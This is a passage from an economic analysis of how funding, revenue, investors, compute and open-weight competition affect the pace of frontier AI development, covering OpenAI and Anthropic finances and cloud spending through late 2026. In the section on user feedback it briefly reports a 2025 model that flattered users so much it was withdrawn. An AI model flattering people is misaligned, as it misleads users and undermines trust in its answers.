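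The second winter was more international than the first. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987 when cheaper general-purpose machines matched their performance, and DARPA cut its AI spending again. Neural network research continued on small budgets. In 1989, researchers at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits, and in 1997 two researchers in Europe published the LSTM, a network design that the transformer later replaced.

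These cuts reduced spending on researchers but had little effect on the growth of compute. Chips kept improving because people bought personal computers and, later, video games. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows about a millionfold in forty years, and AI researchers got this improvement without having to fund it. If modern methods depended mainly on compute, more funding in 1975 would not have produced them much sooner. That would explain why the winters seem to have done little lasting damage, but it's hard to test. AI Impacts lists the AI winters as a plausible case of resisted temptation but has not investigated them.

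The AI winters are therefore a poor guide to what a funding cut would do today. Frontier laboratories and their partners now pay for much of the growth in advanced chips, so a collapse in AI investment would slow growth in both the number of researchers and the supply of compute.

### When did outside pressure work?

| Technology | Worldwide frontier | Delay or slowdown | Inputs | Prize for going ahead |
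|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Moved to France and South Korea, then slowed | Lasting slowdown | Concentrated: few reactor builders, visible sites | Large, but fossil fuels were a substitute |
| GM crops | Mostly moved to the Americas | Little visible delay, except for wheat | A few seed companies, many farmers | Moderate, with no military value |
| Cloning and embryo editing | Stopped for births, continued for medicine | Long pause | Widely available | Small or distant |
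| Supersonic airliners | Went backwards | Lasting | Very concentrated: three national programmes | Small for airlines; military work continued |
| AI, 1973 and late 1980s | Partly moved, probably slowed somewhat | Unclear | Few funders, but compute came from other industries | Uncertain at the time |

Pressure worked best when the people deciding whether to go ahead with a technology had little to gain from it. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its own examples apply to AI. Society might gain a great deal from more nuclear power, but much of the gain is cleaner air, which a utility can't sell. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily. Countries showed less restraint when a technology offered a large military advantage, but they still showed some. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Grace counts the effort to limit their spread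 as a success, although Barnett and colleagues cite these weapons as proof that countries will not give up a unique capability.

The effect of a rule also depended on where it applied. European rules could not stop companies that already had large markets in the Americas, whereas a US ban removed routes that any supersonic airliner needed to make money. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives a similar example from the pandemic, when Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did. Their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was in the West. A rule in the leading country can therefore slow the frontier even if other countries don't copy it, at least until they catch up.

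Concentrated inputs made rules easier to enforce, but they weren't essential when the professionals involved agreed with the rule, as in embryo editing. Such agreement is harder to get in a large field, and AI Impacts notes that many people have already invested their careers in AI. It also notes that inspectors may struggle to distinguish a data centre training a model from one updating a search engine.

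The slowdowns also lasted longest where engineers had to build and sell a technology to improve it. A halt to reactor orders stopped the learning that would have made the next reactor cheaper. Embryo editing was different, because laboratories could keep improving CRISPR on other cells. AI Impacts is very uncertain about which pattern AI would follow, since an AI laboratory might make a lot of progress with little deployment.

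### Choosing cases that fit

All of these technologies are famous partly because something seemed to stop them, so we can't use them to estimate how often pressure works. Larger collections have the same problem. AI Impacts finds cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching related work, then picks promising ones. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the researcher Matthijs Maas, argues that many abandoned technologies had once looked inevitable. Maas also has a list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more analysis. Some of these technologies may have failed because they were worse than the alternatives.

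In other cases, restrictions and funding refusals did not stop the technology. Biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species in 1974, and agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. By 1978 a company had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria. Britain's Medical Research Council refused in 1971 to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe's work on in vitro fertilisation. The two men found private money, and the first baby conceived this way was born in 1978. The US government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years, according to Barnett and colleagues.

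Lists of inventions have the opposite bias, because they leave out technologies that nobody built. Kevin Kelly, a writer who believes that technologies converge, concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that convincing proof would require running history more than once. A more practical test would start with every technology that faced strong opposition in a given year, whatever happened to it later, and count how many fell behind comparable technologies that had faced none. Until someone does this, the historical cases can suggest which conditions matter, but we can't use them to estimate the probability that pressure on AI would succeed.

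## How much does frontier development depend on revenue and investors?

OpenAI received about $13 billion from customers in 2025 and spent about $34 billion. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* first published these figures, which come from audited accounts that the Financial Times also verified.

| OpenAI, billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.1 |
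| Research and development | 7.8 | 19.2 |
| Cost of providing the products | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Operating loss | 8.8 | 20.9 |

In both years OpenAI's operating loss was slightly larger than its research budget. Revenue covered most of the cost of serving customers and finding new ones but left nothing for research, which investors funded. *Leaked financial docs show OpenAI is losing billions of dollars a year* reports that more than half of the 2025 research budget went to Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's compute.

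### Two laboratories in the third quarter of 2026

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

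Anthropic published its own figures on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that US companies must file before selling shares to the public.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over a year | almost 3 times | 12 times |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of about $2.5 billion |
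| Operating result with share-based pay and donations | loss of about $13.5 billion | loss of $0.6 billion |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. In October, OpenAI reported annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $50 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) notes that this was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month before. Axios reported that the higher figure had counted partners' sales in full. In early December, The Wall Street Journal reported that the rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Even at a flat rate, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $12.5 billion, a quarter more than in the third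 quarter.

Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter is a poor measure of how its business is doing. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, attributes the loss to computing costs, but the operating loss, which includes those costs, was only $0.6 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, traces a similar loss in the first half of the year to notes that investors can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, the company records a larger debt, although it pays out no cash. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025.

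Of the two leading independent laboratories, OpenAI still needs investors to pay for its current work, while Anthropic can pay for roughly all of its current work from sales, which it could not do a year earlier.

Anthropic's compute spending also did not rise in step with its revenue from quarter to quarter. Between the first and second quarters, revenue grew by 144% and compute spending by about two-thirds. In the third quarter, revenue growth slowed to 47% while compute spending grew by about three-quarters, to $9.9 billion. Part of that increase came from higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which costs "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts.

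### Bills that fall due before the revenue exists

Anthropic has signed purchase contracts and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150–175 billion of expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Some of the contracts run for twenty years, but about $448 billion is due before the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. That is 2.7 times the rate Anthropic was paying for compute in the third quarter of 2026.

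If revenue grew by the same factor, to an average of about $180 billion a year, Anthropic would be as comfortable financially as it is now. That is plausible, since its revenue has just grown twelvefold. If revenue instead stayed at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, the shortfall would be around $55 billion a year, given that Anthropic's costs apart from compute, share-based pay and donations run at about $18 billion a year. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, which would last a little over two years if the payments were evenly spread. The payments will probably start lower and rise, though, and Anthropic might be able to resell compute it did not need.

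In its filing, Anthropic lists the mismatch between its revenue and its spending commitments as a risk. Its customers mostly pay by use, and many have no long-term contract, but it must pay its suppliers however much revenue it earns.

Those suppliers are also a source of money. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports potential financing of $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, buy its models and sell competing ones. A fall in confidence in Anthropic would affect its investors, lenders and suppliers at the same time, because several of them are the same companies.

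### Revenue as cash and revenue as a signal

A new customer helps a laboratory pay for research in two ways. The customer pays more than it costs to serve them, and the laboratory keeps the difference. The sale also leads investors to expect more sales, so they put money into the laboratory.

At OpenAI, revenue probably matters more as a signal to investors than as a direct source of cash. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* puts its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the products, at 39% in early 2026, so an extra dollar of sales leaves about 39 cents. In November 2026, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or $25 for each dollar of annualised revenue. Sacra cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in from 2026 to 2030, an average of $56 billion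 a year. To raise that much at that valuation, it would have to sell about 4.4% of the company every year. If the valuation rises in proportion to revenue, an extra dollar of annual revenue lets OpenAI raise about $1.10 more a year by selling the same 4.4%, nearly three times the 39 cents it gets directly.

This is an average, and the true effect of one more dollar could be quite different. Investors care about revenue growth and costs as well as the level of revenue. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares, while investors liked Anthropic's restraint.

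Most large cloud companies can fund AI development from revenue they already earn. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together generated roughly $580 billion in cash from their operations in 2025, mostly from advertising, online shopping, software and older cloud services. Their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips) was $381 billion, so as a group they could pay for it without new investors. Managers still had to believe that AI was a better use for the money than dividends, but a fall in the share price alone could not have stopped them. Oracle is the exception, because its capital expenditure in 2025 was already about as large as the cash from its operations.

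Either effect is hard to measure from past growth, because compute also produces revenue. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company's compute grew 9.5-fold and its revenue tenfold from 2023 to 2025, and that more compute would have brought in customers faster, according to Briefly's *OpenAI is still figuring out how to make money*. If she is right, the two grew at similar rates partly because chips led to sales, rather than because sales paid for chips. The economic feedback loop in the model by Cunningham and colleagues requires only that sales pay for chips.

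### What do the cloud companies expect?

Investment on this scale is evidence of what the investors believe. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) worked backwards from the five companies' capital expenditure to the productivity gain that would justify it.

| Billions of dollars | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
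| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

The 2026 figures are based mostly on what managers told shareholders in the spring, and the 2027 figures are Wachter and Wachter's own estimates. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put capital expenditure by its own measure at $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $141 billion the quarter before and within 1% of its February projection. At the forecast level, AI infrastructure would cost the equivalent of 2.4% of US output, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s.

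Wachter and Wachter assume that each company keeps buying capital until the last dollar just earns the return that its investors require, plus depreciation. The amount of capital it wants is then

$$K^* = z\left(\frac{\alpha\,\Omega}{r+\delta}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

where $z$ is productivity in the AI sector, $r$ is the required return, $\delta$ is the yearly depreciation rate and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. $\Omega$ is an allowance for the chance that productivity will jump again. If nothing else changes, a company that becomes twice as productive wants twice as much capital. From the investment expected through 2027, Wachter and Wachter infer a jump in AI-sector productivity of about 2.7 times. That alone would add 5 percentage points to US output by 2030. With further jumps, which they treat as a coin toss each year for two years, the addition could reach 58 points.

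The required return, $r$, also appears in the equation, so a lower required return could in principle produce the same boom. Wachter and Wachter rule this out by assuming that $r$ stays constant, but the assumption doesn't matter much. With an illustrative capital share of one-third, depreciation ($\delta$) of 20% a year and a required return of 10%, $r+\delta$ would have to fall from 30% to about 15.5% for companies to want 2.7 times as much capital without any gain in productivity. Because depreciation alone is 20%, investors would have to accept a return of about −4.5%.

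A more serious problem is that the companies may be investing out of fear. Google might build data centres because a rival with better AI could take over its search business, even if the data centres earned less than investors require. In that case the method overstates how much productivity Google expects. The companies could also be wrong, as telephone companies were about demand for fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. The estimate is still useful as a measure of how much productivity is needed for the spending to continue.

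The same equation shows why investment reacts more strongly than the desired amount of capital to a change in the required return. If a company has 100 units of capital, loses 20 to depreciation and wants 150 next year, it has to buy 70. If the required return then rises from 10% to 12%, the amount it wants falls by 9%, to 136 units, but its purchases fall by 20%, to 56. For AI, the purchases are new chips, and growth in the supply of chips has gone along with growth in capability.

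The cloud companies are also more exposed than they were. Their forecast capital expenditure for 2026 is about 30% above their 2025 operating cash flow, so unless cash flow grows that much, they will need to borrow or draw on their reserves. Part of their spending also depends on the laboratories. Wachter and Wachter base Amazon's 2027 figure partly on contracts to supply OpenAI and Anthropic, so a laboratory's failure to raise money could give Amazon less reason to build.

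### How progress can outrun adoption, and then stop doing so

A laboratory can spend ahead of its customers for as long as someone fills the gap. But the gap grows even when the business doesn't get any worse. Take a laboratory whose costs are always twice its revenue, with both tripling every year:

| Year | Revenue | Costs | Investors must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
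| 1 | $30 billion | $60 billion | $30 billion |
| 2 | $90 billion | $180 billion | $90 billion |
| 3 | $270 billion | $540 billion | $270 billion |

Revenue covers half of the laboratory's costs every year, but in year 3 the laboratory must still raise almost twice the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised in its whole history by October 2026. By then it must either cover a larger share of its costs from revenue or grow more slowly, and its research budget depends directly on how many people buy the product for the first time. In 2025, OpenAI expected this strain to peak late in the decade. Fortune (2025) reported that the company projected an operating loss equal to about three-quarters of its revenue in 2028.

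Changes in expectations can bring that moment forward without any warning in the sales figures. A standard formula for the value of a company whose profits grow forever at a constant rate is

$$V = \frac{\pi}{r-g}$$

where $\pi$ is next year's profit, $r$ is the required return and $g$ is the growth rate. With a required return of 15% and expected growth of 10%, the company is worth 20 times next year's profit. If investors lower their growth forecast to 7.5%, it is worth 13.3 times, a third less, and not one customer has left. The formula is too simple for a company with no profit yet, but young companies are if anything more sensitive, because more of their value lies in the distant future.

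It is less clear what a laboratory would cut. Research was the only large cost that OpenAI could have cut in 2025 without losing current customers. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a claim that its business will lose to rivals unless AI comes to improve itself. If that is right, managers would have a reason to protect research and cut something else. Shareholders could not easily overrule them, because after the share sale Anthropic's founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake will generally choose most of the board. But that control would not help the company raise new money if it needed it.

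The frontier as a whole is less exposed to a loss of funding than any one laboratory. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose operations generated about $165 billion of cash in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had at most a narrow lead over DeepMind in compute at the end of that year. If investors abandoned the independent laboratories, DeepMind could carry on, and might hire their researchers and buy chips cheaply. But it would also face less competition, and Alphabet's shareholders might then ask why it needed to spend so much. A collapse in funding would therefore probably slow the frontier, but not to the pace that the independent laboratories could fund from their own sales.

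### The share-price falls of autumn 2026

Investors' expectations fell in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November and ended about 12% below its October record. The financial site 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Another drop on 4 December left the Nasdaq slightly below its level on 5 November.

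If revenue and investors matter as much as the accounts suggest, a large enough fall should change how much laboratories can raise, then what they order, and only much later what their models can do. There are some signs of the first change. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described Anthropic as worth around $2 trillion in late October. By 11 November, The Straits Times reported that it was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it listed its shares. The first figure reflects what traders thought and the second what the company hoped to get, so the actual fall may be smaller than the 30% they imply.

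Even a real fall of 30% would hardly limit Anthropic, because its valuation would still be 45% above the $965 billion at which it raised $65 billion in May (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI was still raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion six days after the November fall. It had postponed its own listing until 2027, but the market can't have been the reason, because OpenAI's president was already talking about that date on the day of the fall.

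The more money a laboratory still has to raise, the more a lower share price hurts it. If OpenAI raised its whole projected shortfall of $278 billion at once, new investors would own 18% of the company if it were valued at $1.25 trillion before the investment. They would own 31% at half that valuation and 48% at $300 billion. Existing owners would probably accept giving up 18% but might well refuse to give up 48%. Small falls in share prices may therefore not affect research spending, while a fall of three-quarters could end a fundraising round.

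The second step, from money to orders, will take longer to observe. Anthropic published its $895 billion of commitments three days before the November fall, so that total is a good baseline. Its next filings will show whether it has cancelled contracts or signed fewer. Four of the five big spenders reported results in late October and normally update their spending plans in late January or early February. Borrowing costs could change sooner, most likely at Oracle, which in February 2026 had to arrange $50 billion of financing for its next year of building. A month of lower share prices is too little to show that frontier development would continue through a long slump, because most contracts for 2027 chips predate the fall and chips already in data centres keep running regardless of share prices.

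### What laboratories learn from their users

Customers also provide data, though there is no good estimate of how much it adds to capability.

Feedback from users can improve a narrow product. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reported in September 2025 that it was retraining its code-suggestion model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This method suits code suggestions because users accept or reject each one within seconds. Feedback on general conversation is less reliable. In April 2025, OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional training signal, and the resulting model flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

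Revenue is also a poor guide to how much usable data a laboratory gets. OpenAI and Anthropic let consumers choose whether their chats are used for training, but by default they do not train on business customers' data. Businesses now account for more than half of OpenAI's revenue. A large software company that adopts an AI model may therefore fund a lot of research while adding little to the training data, although the laboratory can still learn from its complaints what the model does badly. Laboratories can also use revenue from businesses to pay experts to write practice problems, which can replace some of the data those businesses don't share.

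### Customers and researchers want the same chips

In the short run, more customers can slow research, because a chip serving customers can't run experiments at the same time, and demand has been growing faster than supply. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) compares about tenfold annual growth in the use of AI models with 3- to 4-fold growth in the capacity to run them. Researchers also want more inference compute. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Epoch AI's Luke Emberson measured how much OpenAI's researchers used AI for programming, valued at what customers would have paid.

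Laboratories mostly keep secret how they divide their compute, and Cunningham and colleagues count this among the biggest unknowns in their model. OpenAI's accounts give a rough idea. Of the money it spent on research and on providing products, about 75% went to research in 2024 and 72% in 2025. These figures include salaries, so the split of compute may differ, but there is no sign that serving paying customers had crowded out research by then. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai put 58% of all its spending into research compute in the first half of 2025. Anthropic has since proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that laboratories regularly publish how they allocate compute, and has released a snapshot of its own allocation.

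*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates what such a disclosure might look like, with 66% of compute going to capabilities research. If a rush of customers forced a laboratory with that split to move 10 percentage points of its compute from research to serving them, research would lose 15% of its compute. If the laboratory's total compute was growing fourfold a year, research compute would return to its old level after about six weeks. The extra revenue might more than make up for this one-off delay by paying for chips the laboratory could not otherwise have afforded.

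The trade-off becomes harder as laboratories take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending has tripled each year and Anthropic's has quadrupled. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

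Laboratories have been able to increase their compute faster than the world total because most AI chips still go to other users. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute. A laboratory that started at 10% and quadrupled its compute each year, while the world total grew 2.5-fold, would need every AI chip in the world within five years. Well before then, its growth would have to slow towards the rate at which manufacturers can expand production. More money from customers or investors could then speed up frontier development only by getting more chip factories built or by outbidding other users for existing chips.

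## Do open-weight releases speed up or slow down the frontier?

Once an open-weight model's trained parameters are public, any company with suitable chips can sell access to the model without paying for its training, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. A laboratory that sells a closed model of similar ability then has to cut its price or lose customers. Laboratories pay for chips with revenue and with money from investors who expect more revenue, so open-weight releases could slow the frontier by reducing both. They could also speed it up by spreading methods, bringing in more researchers and making it risky for a leading laboratory to stop improving its models.

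### What is a lead worth?

Appropriability is economists' term for how much of an invention's value the inventor can keep. Suppose a new model earns a profit of $1.5 billion a month until an open-weight model matches it, and $0.2 billion a month after that. With no match, it earns $18 billion in its first year. If a match arrives after four months, it earns $7.6 billion, so imitation cuts the first-year return to the training run by more than half.

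But the laboratory also has to consider what it would earn without the new model. In an invented example, its old model earns $1 billion a month if no open-weight model matches it and $0.2 billion if one does. Without open-weight rivals, the new model adds $0.5 billion a month, or $6 billion over the year. With them, it adds $1.3 billion a month for as long as its lead lasts, so a four-month lead is worth $5.2 billion and a six-month lead $7.8 billion. Open-weight rivals therefore weaken the incentive to train if the lead is shorter than about 4.6 months and strengthen it if the lead is longer. In both cases the laboratory earns less in total, so it may have less of its own cash for training even when it has more reason to train.

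Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues built a general model of this trade-off in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). Two companies are either level or one step apart. A leader earns profit $\pi$, a laggard earns nothing, and level companies earn $(1-\Delta)\pi$ each, so $\Delta$ measures how hard they compete. Each company chooses a research effort $n$, the rate at which it moves one step ahead, at a cost of $n^2/2$. A laggard can also catch up by copying, which costs nothing and happens at rate $h$. If interest rates are close to zero, level companies choose

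$$n = \sqrt{h^2 + 2\Delta\pi} - h$$

Competition raises their effort and copying lowers it. With $\pi = 1$, $\Delta = 0.5$ and $h = 0$ (no copying), effort is 1. If $h$ rises to 0.5, effort falls to 0.62. If $\Delta$ then rises to 1, effort returns to 1. An open-weight release plausibly raises both $h$ and $\Delta$, so the formula alone does not show whether the release raises or lowers effort.

But more competition discourages a company that is behind, because catching up would only win it a share of a market with thin profits. As competition increases, innovation therefore rises and then falls, in an inverted U. Rivals tend to stay level when competition is weak, so more of it makes them race. When competition is already strong, one company has usually pulled ahead, and more competition discourages the other. Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in the patents of British companies from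 1973 to 1994, and the curve was steeper in industries where companies had similar technology.

The model assumes that a leader can never get more than one step ahead, and so does no research. This fits AI badly, because frontier laboratories keep training while they lead. The model's other result, that competition spurs close rivals and discourages distant ones, is more likely to apply to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are certainly close, and the effect of open-weight models depends on how near they are to those two.

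### How many months behind?

For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time between the first day a public closed model reached the same score on a general index and the day the open-weight model became available. Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its capabilities index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version limited to cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, with nine public ones.

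| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| General index, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China) | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December 2026 |
| General index, best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | 6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

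The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that some open-weight developers tune their models to public tests. Researchers' daily use of the models also suggests this. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues gave the open-weight Kimi K3 a higher test score than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but still prefer Fable for their own work.

It is unclear whether the gap between open-weight and leading models is closing. Epoch AI estimated the average gap at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Cloutier and colleagues instead measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of each new kind, and found 8.5 months for models that reason at length and about five to six months for models that work as agents. Open-weight developers may therefore be getting faster at copying each breakthrough while the leaders move on just as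 quickly.

A gap of a few months is also larger than it sounds. The four-month gap that Epoch AI found between open and closed models corresponded to 8 points on its index. When the index came out, Epoch AI found that a 5-point increase corresponded to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could handle. At that rate, the closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as the open models could.

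### DeepSeek's R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model. DeepSeek published the weights under a licence that allowed commercial use and let others train models on R1's answers. It also released six smaller models and a paper that explained the method. The model tried each mathematics or programming problem several times, a program checked the answers, and training reinforced the attempts that did better than average. DeepSeek kept its training data and code private. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

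On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting the company's value by almost $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss in stock market history. Investors feared that laboratories would need fewer chips. Within ten days, Alphabet and Amazon announced 2025 investment plans of about $75 billion and $100 billion, and both spent more than they had planned. The five largest cloud companies raised their combined capital expenditure by about two-thirds that year. Nvidia's shares passed their old level in June.

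Rival laboratories responded in mixed ways. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring some releases forward, and then that its lead would be smaller than in earlier years. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, priced 63% below o1-mini, and gave free users access. But it had already promised the model for around the end of January, so the date was not a response to R1. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February at the same price as its predecessor. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% in June, too late to attribute to R1 with any confidence.

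R1 therefore did not cause a general retreat from spending, although companies had planned much of their 2025 spending before it came out. The episode is weaker evidence that open-weight releases don't hurt the leading labs' profits, because few customers switched to R1. Cloutier and colleagues even claim that nobody used it for economically valuable work.

R1's paper probably helped laggards more than leaders, since OpenAI already knew how to train reasoning models. Leaders may still benefit from what outsiders do with open models. For example, Whitfill and colleagues could estimate the effect of training compute on the time horizon because Meta and Alibaba had published families of models in several sizes. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) reports that by August 2026 developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone. Most such work adapts a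 model to a particular use, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists savings in compute, capital and time for new applications among the benefits of open weights. Nobody has counted how many ideas from this work frontier laboratories adopt.

### Kimi K3 and the price cuts of 2026

Kimi K3 was a more serious commercial threat. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled it on 17 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The delivery company DoorDash was using Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for easier ones.

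Chip shares fell about 10% that week. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) quotes an analyst who said the estimated value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by $314 billion. But K3 cannot explain all of the fall in chip shares. 金融界 reported that the main chip index had already dropped more than 22% from its June peak by 16 July, the day before K3 was announced. Nvidia lost only 2.2% on the day of the announcement, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026).

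Prices moved more than they had after R1. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80%. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI said it was passing efficiency gains on to customers. *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a post on OpenAI's forum, lists 20% lower serving costs and at least 15% more efficient text generation. Even if these gains are separate and compound, they lower costs by only about 30%. The rest of the cut must have come from savings OpenAI did not list or from its profit margin.

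Competition from open-weight models is a likely reason for OpenAI's price cuts. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, notes that without the cut, Luna would have lost to the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models. Two days before K3 launched, Chang (2026), in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*, reported that Altman was considering large cuts, partly to win customers back from Anthropic, so K3 was not the trigger.

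The prices of the strongest models fell less. OpenAI did not cut the price of its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. In September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Fable 5 in June. Anthropic did cut Fable's price for rereading earlier parts of a conversation by 75%, which Woolf estimated lowered the cost of coding agents by at least 70%. By the end of September, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found comparable to Astra, at a fifth of Astra's price. In this period, new closed models from a laboratory and its rivals reduced the value of its lead as much as open-weight models did.

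Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, quote an economist at the payments company Ramp who expects the price war to make it harder for both laboratories to profit from AI. Their spending has not yet fallen. Anthropic sharply increased its compute spending in the quarter K3 came out, and older contracts do not explain all of the increase because it bought some of the compute at short notice. However, it probably needed much of the extra compute for customers, so the increase does not show that its research budget was unaffected.

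### How much business have open weights taken?

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) cites two studies in which open-weight models cost 70–90% less than closed models of equal ability. One of them, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), found that closed models still handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, although their average price was about six times that of open models. Those figures imply that closed models received about 96% of the spending.

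Open-weight use has grown since then, but no good figure covers the whole market. Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. Cloutier and colleagues put this at twice the volume OpenAI sold to developers at the end of March. OpenRouter's current rankings don't represent the whole market well, because developers now go there specifically for open-weight models.

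The price gap has also narrowed from both sides. Gong Zheng's *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that Moonshot charged more than 3.5 times as much for K3's output as for its predecessor's, and that DeepSeek had also announced price increases. Lower prices need not reduce revenue. At Vercel, which routes requests to many companies' models, the cost per token fell by 57% between April and October 2026 but total spending rose, so customers must have bought more than 2.3 times as many tokens.

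### Do small budgets fall behind or catch up?

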